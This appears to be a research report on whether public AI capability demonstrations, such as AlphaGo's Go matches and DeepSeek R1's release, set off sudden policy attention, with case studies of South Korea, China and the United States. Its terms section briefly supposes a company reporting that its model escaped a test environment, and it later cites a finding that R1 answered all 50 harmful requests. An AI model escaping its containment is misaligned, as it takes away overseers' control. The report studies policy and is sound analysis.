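# Capability demonstrations as triggers of sudden political attention to AI

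## Terms, events and theories of political attention

Governments sometimes start paying attention to artificial intelligence (AI) suddenly. A company shows what a new system can do, and within days or weeks legislators hold hearings, ministers announce funding, and officials draft bills or executive orders on a subject they had mostly left to specialists. An early case came in March 2016, when a computer program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and there have been several since. Political scientists have studied sudden shifts like these for about fifty years, but mainly after oil spills, plane crashes and other disasters, and much less after successful products. It is still unclear how much the product causes the shift, how it does so, and how long the effect lasts.

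### Terms

A capability demonstration is an event that shows an audience what an AI system can do, such as a televised match or the release of a chatbot that anyone can try. Whoever stages or releases it chooses the date, the audience and usually the task. An incident is an unplanned event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits that its developers set. An insider warning is a public statement about a danger by a person who works on AI or used to, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 and began to speak about the risks. People who hear such a warning have to decide whether to trust the speaker, while people who watch a demonstration can judge some of the evidence for themselves.

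An event can be both an incident and a demonstration. If a company reports that its own model escaped from a test environment, the escape is an incident, but the company chooses when to publish the report, which also advertises the model. Writers on AI risk also use the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger to come. Because the term depends on how people interpret an event, one audience can see a demonstration as a warning shot while another sees it as a sales pitch.

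Political attention, also called salience, is the time and space that legislators and officials give an issue in speeches, hearings, bills and orders. The issue frame is the aspect of the issue that people discuss, and it gives attention a direction. AI, for example, may come up as a matter of safety, jobs or competition with a rival country. Policy change is the adoption of a law, a budget or a binding rule. A bill counts as attention when a senator introduces it and as policy change once it is enacted. Executive orders can be both, since signing one shows a president's attention and may also immediately change what agencies do.

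The gap between attention and policy can be wide. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted quarterly mentions of infectious diseases in the Congressional Record (the transcript of floor speeches in the US Congress) and the New York Times from 1995 to 2020, and related them to the number of cases worldwide. COVID-19 far exceeded every earlier outbreak. The researchers report that a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the Record and over 300 per cent more newspaper stories. Those figures look too low. Models of the kind they used normally work on a logarithmic scale, where their coefficients of 0.706 and 3.394 would mean roughly a doubling and a thirtyfold increase. On either reading, newspaper coverage rose far more than mentions in Congress. Congress enacted eleven COVID-19 laws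 between March and the third quarter of 2020. The laws paid for relief, testing and care and loosened existing rules, but DeLeo and colleagues found none that tried to prevent a similar crisis. The gap is wider for school shootings, which regularly fill the agenda but seldom change the law.

### The main events

Five demonstrations recur in discussions of AI and politics.

- AlphaGo, March 2016 and May 2017: a Go program from the London laboratory DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, beat Lee Sedol in Seoul and then Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China.
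- GPT-2, February 2019: the American company OpenAI announced a text-writing model and published it in steps, smaller versions first, to watch for misuse (a staged release).
- ChatGPT, 30 November 2022: OpenAI opened a chatbot to the public through an ordinary web page.
- DeepSeek R1, January 2025: a Chinese company released, free to download, a model close in ability to the best American ones.
- Claude Mythos, 2026: the American company Anthropic gave a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time), unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected organisations (a restricted release).

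None of these was a disaster, so they don't fit easily into theories that political scientists built largely around disasters and social problems. Four of those theories are most relevant here.

### Kingdon: three streams and a window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy to learn why an idea gains political attention when it does. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that three streams of activity run side by side, each at its own pace.

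In the problem stream, statistics, feedback from an existing programme or a dramatic event may persuade people that some condition is a problem government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and drop those that are unworkable or offend prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. The streams usually stay separate. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, making change possible. Even then, someone has to connect them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just caught officials' attention.

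So the solution often exists before the problem that it supposedly solves. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that it has to, because attention tends to move to another subject before anyone has had time to design a response from scratch. They add that most policy windows close unused. The standard example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Birkland's conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), the political right had wanted many or most of its provisions for years. Some advocates worried about AI have adopted the same lesson. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 blog post by gabsherm, urges them to have short draft proposals and friendly congressional staff in place before a crisis. The post cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which drew heavily on recommendations that a commission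 had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied the framework to AI by coding 63 strategy documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. The events and statistics officials cited were overwhelmingly about economic gain and rivalry with other countries. The documents often mentioned ethics, but these concerns seldom led to concrete proposals. Schiff tentatively suggests that privacy advanced further because technical fixes seemed available, while proposals on inequality conflicted with American political values. If that is right, the policy stream had already narrowed how officials could respond to an AI event before ChatGPT was released.

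Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" and used it loosely to cover a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Kingdon thought such symbols reinforced a worry that people already had and were not "a prime mover in agenda setting". Many AI demonstrations fit this account of symbols better than they fit the disaster model. A senator's own use of a chatbot falls under personal experience.

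### Birkland: focusing events

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, found Kingdon's definition of a focusing event too vague to test. In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, he replaced it with a list of conditions for a "potential focusing event". Such an event is sudden and relatively rare. It is harmful or reveals "the possibility of future harms", and those harms are, or could be, concentrated in a definable area or "community of interest". Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will focus.

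In this theory, an event's political effect depends on who mobilises. People who want change use the event as a vivid example of policy failure to draw in new participants, while people who prefer existing policy try to keep the debate from spreading. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and reported that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that such events can lead interest groups to mobilise.

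Two accidents show how visible damage affects the political debate that follows. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified before Congress more often and named the spill, while oil company representatives testified less often and talked about spills in general. Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. Birkland found that the nuclear industry was much more willing to come forward, and that it argued the accident showed the safety systems worked. When the harm is ambiguous, both sides can use the event to support their case, and a demonstration of a powerful AI system is at least as open to dispute.

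Birkland has since become more cautious about his theory. He had assumed that an event clarifies causes and so narrows the debate to a few remedies. By 2019 he thought events often have the opposite effect, because everyone with a favourite proposal puts it forward at once and only a fraction of the proposals get far. Events can break deadlocks or speed up trends, he wrote, but cannot create new policies alone. Similarly, DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods suggesting that policy windows tend to open through accumulated experience of the same problem rather than a single event.

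### Downs: the issue-attention cycle

Birkland's theory concerns how attention rises, while the economist Anthony Downs was more interested in why it falls. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that public interest in most American domestic problems passes through five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

1. Before discovery, the condition exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public pays little notice. Conditions are usually at their worst in this stage.
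2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, brings alarmed discovery. Enthusiasm comes with it, because politicians and voters assume that they can solve the problem fairly quickly.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened and push the subject from their minds, and others are bored. Some newer issue is usually reaching its own second stage by then.
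5. The issue settles into a long twilight of low attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought the cycle had lasting effects. The agencies and programmes that governments create at the peak almost always survive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded during the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s and still running programmes when poverty had faded as a national issue. Problems that have been through the cycle also get more attention on average than they did before discovery. Hogwood and Peters (1985) checked part of this against records of when the US government created and reorganised its agencies. They found that organisational activity normally peaked in the period of greatest public concern or the one just after, which leaves reformers little time.

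Downs listed three characteristics of problems that go through the cycle: only a minority suffers, the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them. AI fits the second condition well but the third badly, because companies keep releasing startling new models. A new demonstration every few months could return the public to the second stage before its interest has fully declined, and Downs's theory does not clearly explain what happens then.

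### Baumgartner and Jones: long stability, sudden bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, first published in 1993, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy in most fields barely changes for years and then changes a great deal in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology. The stable periods depend on what they named policy monopolies, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as arrangements that control both how people define an issue and which institutions may deal with it. For example, as long as everyone regards nuclear power as a technical matter of cheap energy, one agency and one friendly committee can handle it without much interference.

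Specialist bodies can work on hundreds of issues in parallel, but a president or a whole legislature can take up only a few at a time. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* uses this limit to explain both long periods of stable policy and sudden bursts of change. Leaders ignore a field while its specialists cope, but pressure builds, and when leaders do turn to the field they may change a lot. A new image of the issue draws in new committees, which bring new witnesses and more coverage that reinforce the image. The institutions created during the burst then remain, sometimes for decades.

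*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones 2009, 2nd ed.) distinguishes waves of enthusiasm, in which governments build new institutions to promote something, from waves of criticism, in which outsiders break up an existing policy monopoly. An AI demonstration could set off either one. For example, a government may found a research institute after seeing a rival succeed, or want inspectors after seeing a model break into computers.

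For a single event, the four theories lead to rather different expectations.

| Theory | Size of the shift | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy windows (Kingdon) | Large if the event fits a worry officials already have; a disaster can push everything else aside | Short, until attention moves to another problem | Often nothing; otherwise a proposal older than the event |
| Focusing events (Birkland) | Grows with the visible harm and the number of people who might suffer it | Effects appear within about two years and may fade much sooner | A changed agenda and newly active groups; sometimes a law |
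| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Sudden, and out of proportion to any change in real conditions | Brief; interest falls as people learn the cost of a solution | Problem largely unsolved, but new agencies survive |
| Punctuated equilibrium (Baumgartner and Jones) | Usually slight, occasionally huge, with little relation to the size of the event | A short burst, then a new stable period that can last decades | Specialists keep control, or new institutions replace them |

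The theories disagree most sharply over how much the event's own features matter. On Birkland's view, a researcher could learn something useful about the reaction from how much harm an event did and to whom. Baumgartner and Jones give more weight to the pressure that built up beforehand, so the same demonstration might have no effect in one year and overturn a policy field in another.

### A launch that harmed nobody

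Whether a product launch counts as a focusing event depends on how strictly one reads Birkland's conditions. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT as one and analyses 3.8 million tweets about it from the following two months. DeLeo and colleagues had earlier applied the conditions to COVID-19 and concluded that the pandemic did not meet the classic definition.

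ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 was sudden for the public and for legislators, who had no reason to expect it. The ability behind it was less sudden, because OpenAI had published the underlying line of models years before and specialists knew roughly what they could do. COVID-19 failed the test of suddenness because weeks passed between its discovery in China and its spread in the United States. ChatGPT passes if the event is the launch, but probably not if the event is the arrival of the technology.

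Whether the launch was rare depends on which launches it is compared with. Technology companies launch products constantly, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues point out that OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E, caused much less discussion. Launches that reach millions of people within days are rare, but an observer can identify one only after seeing the response. Used that way, the rarity condition assumes the response it should help to explain.

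The harm condition determines whether the launch of ChatGPT qualifies. ChatGPT had injured nobody and destroyed nothing on the day it launched, so the launch qualifies only under the clause about revealing the possibility of future harms, such as lost jobs, cheating in schools and large amounts of false text. That clause is broad, because nearly any powerful technology suggests some future harm to someone. The harm from a collapsed building is plain, but people have to argue that a launch like this one points to future harm, and they disagree about it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that people in programming and mathematical work tended to join the discussion early and take a favourable view, while people whose work centred on writing came later and were more sceptical.

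Those occupational differences help ChatGPT's launch meet the next condition, that the harm should fall on a definable area or community. The launch had no single location, and users in 117 countries tweeted about ChatGPT. DeLeo and colleagues judged that COVID-19 did not meet this condition because it was global. But Birkland allows a community of interest, and professional writers might be one. Here too, the launch qualifies only on the basis of potential harm.

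Simultaneous knowledge is the easiest condition for ChatGPT to meet, because officials and the public could use it on the same day. A restricted release would meet it less well, and would fail it if the company briefed officials before telling the public. COVID-19 failed for this reason, since American health officials knew of the virus at least a week before most of the public.

So the launch qualifies on a generous reading, which depends mostly on the harm clause. Another difficulty, which the list does not cover, is that OpenAI chose the date of its launch and had an interest in the reaction. In his 2019 paper, Birkland wrote that the term mainly describes unexpected events beyond the control of the field's major actors, who cannot gain an advantage by planning them. Rauchfleisch and colleagues, who cite Birkland's earlier work, count events "whether sudden or staged". The date of an earthquake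 has nothing to do with what legislators were already planning, so a researcher can compare the months before and after with some confidence. But a company might release a model when officials are already curious, or alongside a lobbying campaign, and any rise in attention would then combine the effects of the model and the timing.

The control is relative, though. For the American legislators who reacted to DeepSeek R1, the release came closer to an outside shock, because it came from a foreign company that had no part in their debates. Even so, DeepSeek chose the release date, 20 January 2025, which was also the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. This may or may not have been a coincidence.

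### What would have happened without the event

A demonstration caused a hearing if, without the demonstration, the hearing would not have happened, would have come later or would have dealt with something else. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the demonstration. A hearing held soon after a demonstration is weak evidence that the demonstration caused it, because legislators may have planned the hearing beforehand, or a trend already under way may have produced it.

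Three Mile Island shows how easily people can credit a famous event with a change that began earlier. Many believe that the accident ended the growth of American nuclear power, but Baumgartner and Jones, as Birkland recounts, found that the old alliance of regulators and congressional allies had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident, and that civilian nuclear power was by then "for all practical purposes, dead".

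With AI, the effect attributed to a demonstration also depends on the counterfactual. Comparing what happened with a world in which OpenAI never opened ChatGPT to the public, but the models behind it still existed, isolates the effect of showing the ability. Comparing it with a world without the models adds the effect of having the ability, which would probably have reached politicians some other way, perhaps through a rival's launch a few months later. Claims that a demonstration "changed everything" often fail to distinguish between these comparisons.

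Researchers have four main ways to infer what would have happened without a demonstration. Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by checking whether the dated steps it implies took place. It can show whether officials acted on a demonstration or had drafted their plan before they saw it. Counts of articles, speeches and bills can show whether attention jumped above its earlier trend and how quickly it fell back, though another event in the same week may have caused the jump. In experiments, researchers show a demonstration to some randomly chosen people and not to others, which can isolate its effect on opinions, but usually in settings unlike a real legislature. Forecasts recorded before an event can show whether anyone understands these shifts well enough to predict them, which is much harder than explaining them afterwards.

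## AlphaGo and DeepSeek R1: a rival's achievement

Lee Sedol, South Korea's best-known Go player, lost the last of his five games against AlphaGo on 15 March 2016. Two days later, President Park Geun-hye gathered officials and AI experts at her office, and the government announced it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on the country's AI industry by 2020. Yonhap, the national news agency, called the meeting "hastily-arranged" and reported that Park had described AlphaGo as a wake-up call (*Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*, 2016).

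No ministry designs a five-year research programme in two days, so some of the work must have existed already, though how much is unclear. People who say the match led to the plan may mean that without it officials would have produced no such plan, or would have produced it later or with less money. Or they may mean only that the match gave officials a good moment to announce what they had already decided. Dated documents can help distinguish these claims for South Korea and for the other two cases below.

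| Claim | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The event caused the plan | An order to start drafting, dated soon after the event, and no earlier draft or budget request | A draft, or a minister's announcement of one, from before the event |
| The event accelerated or enlarged the plan | An earlier draft with a later deadline or a smaller sum | The same deadline and sum before and after |
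| The event served as justification | Contents that officials had settled beforehand, with the event appearing in speeches but not in working papers | New contents that make sense only as a response |

### South Korea: existing programmes and a larger sum

Korean specialists had been asking for a national AI policy for months. The government's technology assessment committee met to discuss AI on 11 September 2015 and compiled a reader of articles for the meeting, *인공지능 자료집* (기술영향평가위원회, 2015). On 16 December the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory, sent the president's science advisory council a report proposing ways to improve national competitiveness in AI, *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안*. In it, 오 (Oh), 윤 (Yoon) and colleagues (2015) complained that the country invested little in AI and had no systematic national support for it. They asked for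 a committee to coordinate the ministries, a shared computing platform for small firms, and long-term research on systems modelled on the brain.

The government was also already funding AI. Kim (2016), in *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언*, a paper on AI trends and national policy, put the science ministry's 2015 AI budget at 38 billion won. In 2013 the ministry had started Exobrain, a ten-year project to build software that could advise professionals such as doctors and lawyers, and in 2014 it had started a project on understanding images and video. Kim, an ETRI researcher who had also worked on the December report, thought this inadequate. The average grant was under 200 million won, and nobody coordinated the ministries. The journal received the paper on 15 February 2016 and accepted it on 7 March, two days before Lee Sedol's first game.

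The best evidence about the plan itself comes from the trade press. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published on the day of the final game, reported that the science ministry had decided to "speed up" its work on an "intelligence information society". That work included support for a privately run AI research institute, due to open in the first half of the year, and flagship research projects. Both appeared in the government's announcement two days later. At a meeting with industry on 14 March, the trade ministry had also promised to raise its annual research funding for robots, drones and self-driving cars from 13 billion won to 20 billion.

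If the ministry sped up its work on the institute, that work had already begun. But the article came out after four of the five games, and it doesn't show whether the ministry had thought of the institute in January or the previous week.

*지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of investment priorities by Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the state institute that evaluates research spending, projected that the government's existing AI programmes would have cost about 744 billion won by 2020 anyway. That leaves roughly 260 billion of new money in the promised trillion, an increase of about a third over the spending already expected.

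Even the 744 billion figure depends on a broad definition of AI. Brain science received over a third of the 2016 total of 135.2 billion won, while machine learning, the technique that made AlphaGo possible, received 2.9 billion. After the announcement, ministries and companies competed hard for the grants, and Lee Dong-wook noted that some had just relabeled existing projects as AI.

The match probably accelerated the Korean plan and enlarged it somewhat. It was more than a justification for the plan, because proposals from a state laboratory often go nowhere, and this laboratory had an obvious interest in larger AI budgets. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said a year later in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* that the government had given AI little attention before the match and that investing in it had since become "a popular government catchphrase".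 The match moved the subject from specialists to the president, the kind of shift that punctuated-equilibrium theory describes.

At the AI meeting, Park Geun-hye also announced a council to overhaul research and development in general, and on the same day she repeated an old call for labour reform.

The attention lasted for at least the rest of the year. On 10 August the government made AI one of its national strategic projects, with 768 billion won, although it is unclear how much of this overlapped with the trillion won announced in March. The research institute opened in October, some months late, according to a chronology by SPRi, South Korea's software policy institute. A long-term plan for the whole government followed on 27 December, even though parliament had by then impeached Park over an unrelated corruption scandal. *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (Sung and Hwang, 2017)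 cites the plan as part of the official response to the match.

### China: the "Sputnik moment"

The Chinese case is more famous, but the evidence for it is weaker. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in Wuzhen in three games, the last on 27 May 2017. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

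The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's business in China, made the best-known case for a link between AlphaGo and China's AI plan in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into founding NASA and spending heavily on science. He wrote that more than 280 million Chinese people watched the Lee Sedol match and that the country "plunged into an artificial-intelligence fever" overnight. The government issued its plan less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat.

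The New York Times had already reported something similar from two people closer to the government, unnamed professors who had advised officials on the plan. At the time, Quartz summarised their view cautiously, writing that the Go defeats had "played a role" in China's ambitions. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports a stronger version from the same interviews, that the professors called AlphaGo's mastery of the game a "Sputnik moment" and that officials had immediately reconsidered their AI strategy. The professors were in a position to know, but advisers who want more money for their field have reason to stress a shock, and their account is a recollection of the mood among officials, with no document to support it.

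If the claim is about the Ke Jie match, the dates contradict it. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan gives 8 July as the day the State Council completed it, six weeks after the last game. The plan sets numerical targets for three separate years and covers research, industry, schooling, law, policing and defence, so many ministries would have had to agree on it. Drafting had also begun well before the match. In March 2017 the science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters at the annual session of parliament that officials were preparing a national AI plan and would publish it soon.

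Other parts of the government had also acted on AI. In February, AI was added to the official list of science "megaprojects", which brings substantial funding. The central planning agency also agreed to finance a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu. The prime minister's annual report that spring mentioned AI for the first time.

Censors told Chinese websites not to carry the Ke Jie match live, so it was not the national spectacle that Kai-Fu Lee's account suggests.

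The Lee Sedol match, fourteen months earlier, is a more plausible cause, and Ding calls it "one turning point" in China's view of AI. The dates allow for an effect, but the evidence is mixed. A year before the match, at the parliamentary session of March 2015, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project, as Kim reported in the Korean paper. The government also launched its "Internet Plus" programme, which later gained an AI component, in 2015. A robotics plan followed in April 2016 and a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus in May, so soon after the match that officials had almost certainly been working on both before it.

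AI also did not rise quickly up the list of priorities, as one would expect if officials had reconsidered their strategy immediately. When the government announced fifteen megaprojects in July 2016, four months after the match, AI was not among them, and it was added only seven months later. The five-year plan for strategic industries, also from 2016, placed AI sixth among 69 tasks, behind broadband and the improvement of radio and television networks. Although sixth is a high rank, and the state may have settled the July list before anyone could add AI, the sequence looks more like a steady rise over two years than a sudden reversal.

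A rival explanation for the timing is that China was responding to American AI policy. In October 2016 the Obama administration published a national AI research strategy and a report on preparing for AI's effects. Ding found that Chinese experts and officials followed foreign AI strategies closely and used America's in particular as a reference point. The State Council's own account of why it acted fits this explanation better than it fits AlphaGo's influence. Its section on the strategic situation stresses that major developed countries were adopting AI strategies and trying to seize the initiative, and it doesn't mention any match. But a government might be embarrassed to admit that a game had influenced it, so the omission proves little by itself.

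Ding's main finding is that the plan formalised existing investments and signalled their priority. Crucial elements came from earlier science and technology plans, and cities and companies had already begun their own planning. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, add that the plan redirected existing government venture capital funds towards AI rather than creating new financial mechanisms. In their account, it grew out of a broader economic strategy, above all the industrial policy Made in China 2025.

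Kai-Fu Lee cites the surge in private investment in Chinese AI as a response to the plan, but the timing doesn't fit this claim well either. China's share of global investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, and the State Council didn't publish the plan until more than half of 2017 had passed.

At most, the record supports the view that the Lee Sedol match may have sped up a policy already on its way, and that both matches later served as a convenient way to explain it. To show more, a researcher would need the date leaders ordered the plan, and drafts from before and after March 2016. It would also help to know when the Chinese Academy of Engineering began work on "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", the proposal that became the megaproject. If the academy started after the match and cited it, Kai-Fu Lee's argument would be much stronger.

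The comparison between AlphaGo and Sputnik is less dramatic than people usually suppose, because Sputnik enlarged and sped up programmes that Americans had already begun. The United States had been building its own satellite since 1955, and NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an existing agency. The comparison is fair if AlphaGo similarly enlarged and sped up existing programmes in China.

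By 2018 Chinese leaders were hearing about AI mainly as a contest between states. In a lecture to the standing committee of China's parliament, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu called AI a new high ground in strategic competition, according to the translation in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). He cited AlphaGo as one example of progress, alongside face recognition and skin cancer diagnosis.

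### The United States after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and most American politicians took a week to notice. In December the company had published the model on which it built R1 and claimed that the final training run had cost under $6 million, but politicians in Washington had barely reacted. Then DeepSeek's free app climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart over a weekend, and on Monday 27 January the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by 17 per cent. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors feared that good models might need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

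On the Sunday, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Donald Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries". Park Geun-hye had used the same phrase about AlphaGo nine years before.

The alarm over R1 came a week after the model's release, so measures taken before the alarm could not have been responses to it. Trump's executive order of 23 January, which called for American dominance in AI and an action plan within 180 days, fell within that week. It built on his revocation of Joe Biden's AI order on 20 January, inauguration day, which the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised. The Stargate project, a private plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, was announced on 21 January and had been in preparation for much longer.

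| Measure | Date | Older than R1? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule limiting exports of AI chips to most countries (the "diffusion rule") | 13 January 2025 | Yes, by a week; controls on China began in October 2022 | The Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025, before it took effect |
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | US Navy, 24 January; Texas, 31 January; New York, 10 February; Virginia, 11 February | No, but officials copied earlier bans on TikTok | Agencies and states applied them at once |
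| Senator Josh Hawley's bill to cut AI trade, research and investment ties with China | 29 January | The bill was new; Hawley's wish to separate the two economies was old | Neither chamber voted on it in 2025 |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood | 6 February | No; its model was the TikTok law of December 2022 | Not enacted as a separate law in 2025, but the defence act of that December barred DeepSeek from Pentagon systems |
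| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, made for the Chinese market | April 2025 | It extended the existing controls | The administration reversed it in July 2025 |

R1 clearly caused the device bans, since they name DeepSeek and nobody had proposed them before, but the idea already existed. Congress had barred TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, from federal devices in 2022, more than two years after Hawley first proposed it. Legislators who wanted to respond to DeepSeek could propose the same ban for it. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready in the policy stream, which helps explain how Gottheimer and LaHood had a bill ten days after the market fell.

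R1's part in the H20 decision is harder to judge. On 30 January the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on competition with China urged the White House to consider restricting the chip, and cited DeepSeek. The licence requirement came in April, during a much wider trade war with China, and lasted about three months. In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the considerably more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

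As with Three Mile Island, both sides of an existing debate could cite the event as evidence. DeepSeek had trained its models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export controls and which Washington barred from China in 2023. Opponents of the controls said R1 showed that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that January that R1 made the controls more important, because a rival who can use chips well gains more from each additional one. In March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled, and asked in the same submission for relief from US states' AI laws.

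Little of the public discussion of R1 on Reddit concerned chips and trade, the subjects that occupied Washington. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts about AI models before and after each major release between 2022 and 2025. R1 had the worst reception of any model in the data. The share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by about 8. Users admired the engineering but complained about censorship, access and reliability. The comparison covers only people who post in Reddit's AI forums, and it does not show what influenced legislators.

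### From a rival's success to a competition frame

In all three countries, officials described a foreign company's success as a sign that their own country was falling behind or soon might be. The path from event to policy seems fairly simple. A rival's demonstration invites a comparison between countries, which brings the subject to people responsible for national standing, such as presidents, industry ministries and committees on China. They can use existing tools, such as research budgets and export licences, faster than anyone can design a new kind of rule. Domestic companies usually support them, since they benefit from both subsidies and bans on competitors.

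The three cases fit the claim that such demonstrations lead to funding or trade barriers more often than safety rules, with some exceptions. South Korea offered money and promised to loosen regulation. Its trade ministry also proposed a private committee on ethical questions and fears about jobs, but did so to build consensus for the wider use of AI. China offered money and planning on a far larger scale. Its plan also called for the first ethical norms by 2020, and for laws and the ability to assess AI's security by 2025, but the State Council put industrial growth first and left most of the legal work for later.

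The United States responded to R1 with bans and chip controls, not large new public spending. A reasonable guess is that governments spend to catch up when they think they are behind, and try to restrict their rivals when they think they are ahead. Three cases are far too few to establish that, and the American choice may owe as much to Republican views on spending.

A simple explanation for the missing safety rules is that a program that plays Go cannot hurt anyone, so officials in Seoul and Beijing had no harm to regulate, whoever had built it. R1 is a better test, because evidence of possible harm appeared within days. Researchers at Cisco, an American network equipment company, reported on 31 January 2025 that R1 had answered all 50 harmful requests they sent it. American legislators who mentioned the model's dangers mostly meant Chinese access to users' data, and they proposed removing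 the app from official phones. On 11 February the vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

Even so, R1 did not produce Vance's view, and the administration already opposed AI regulation before the market fell. The competition frame was also already in place in all three countries. ETRI had written about international competitiveness in 2015, Chinese planners had compared themselves with the United States for years, and American export controls dated from 2022. These cases suggest that a rival's success strengthens an existing competition frame and brings it to more powerful people, but none of them shows that it can create the frame.

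Comparing countries' responses to AlphaGo's March 2016 match can help separate the effect of a rival's achievement from the effect of the technology itself. South Korea, whose champion had lost, responded in two days, while most Americans barely noticed, according to Kai-Fu Lee. That is roughly what one would expect if defeat by a foreign rival mattered more than the ability AlphaGo demonstrated.

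Japan, where Go also matters a great deal, was already expanding its work on AI before the match. Kim's paper, which the journal received in February 2016, described three Japanese ministries cooperating on AI, a new research centre due to start that year, and a large budget increase. Japan set up a national AI strategy council in April, a month after the match, but the date alone does not show that it was a third Asian government reacting to AlphaGo. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the Russian world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Russia was in a deep economic slump and launched no national AI programme.

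The response to a rival also depends on which government office handles it. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app on 30 January 2025, and in mid-February South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended for about two months while the company changed how it handled personal data. Both were enforcing existing privacy laws, much as they would have against any other company that mishandled data. Within China, R1 was a success, and Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership usually tightens control when it feels strong and loosens it to promote growth when it feels behind. After R1 the leadership promised new and better AI laws, but a weak economy was also pushing it to spread AI as fast as possible, and in mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan could not yet tell which would prevail.

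## The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote text, on 14 February 2019, three years after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. OpenAI was an American company, so this time American politicians were not seeing a foreign rival pull ahead. Instead, the company was warning the public that its own product might be dangerous. Congress heard about GPT-2 within four months, but mostly from OpenAI.

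### What OpenAI released, and when

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a short prompt, it could continue for a page or more in a similar style. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included several samples, which the company said it had chosen by hand. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, the model wrote something reasonable about half the time. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

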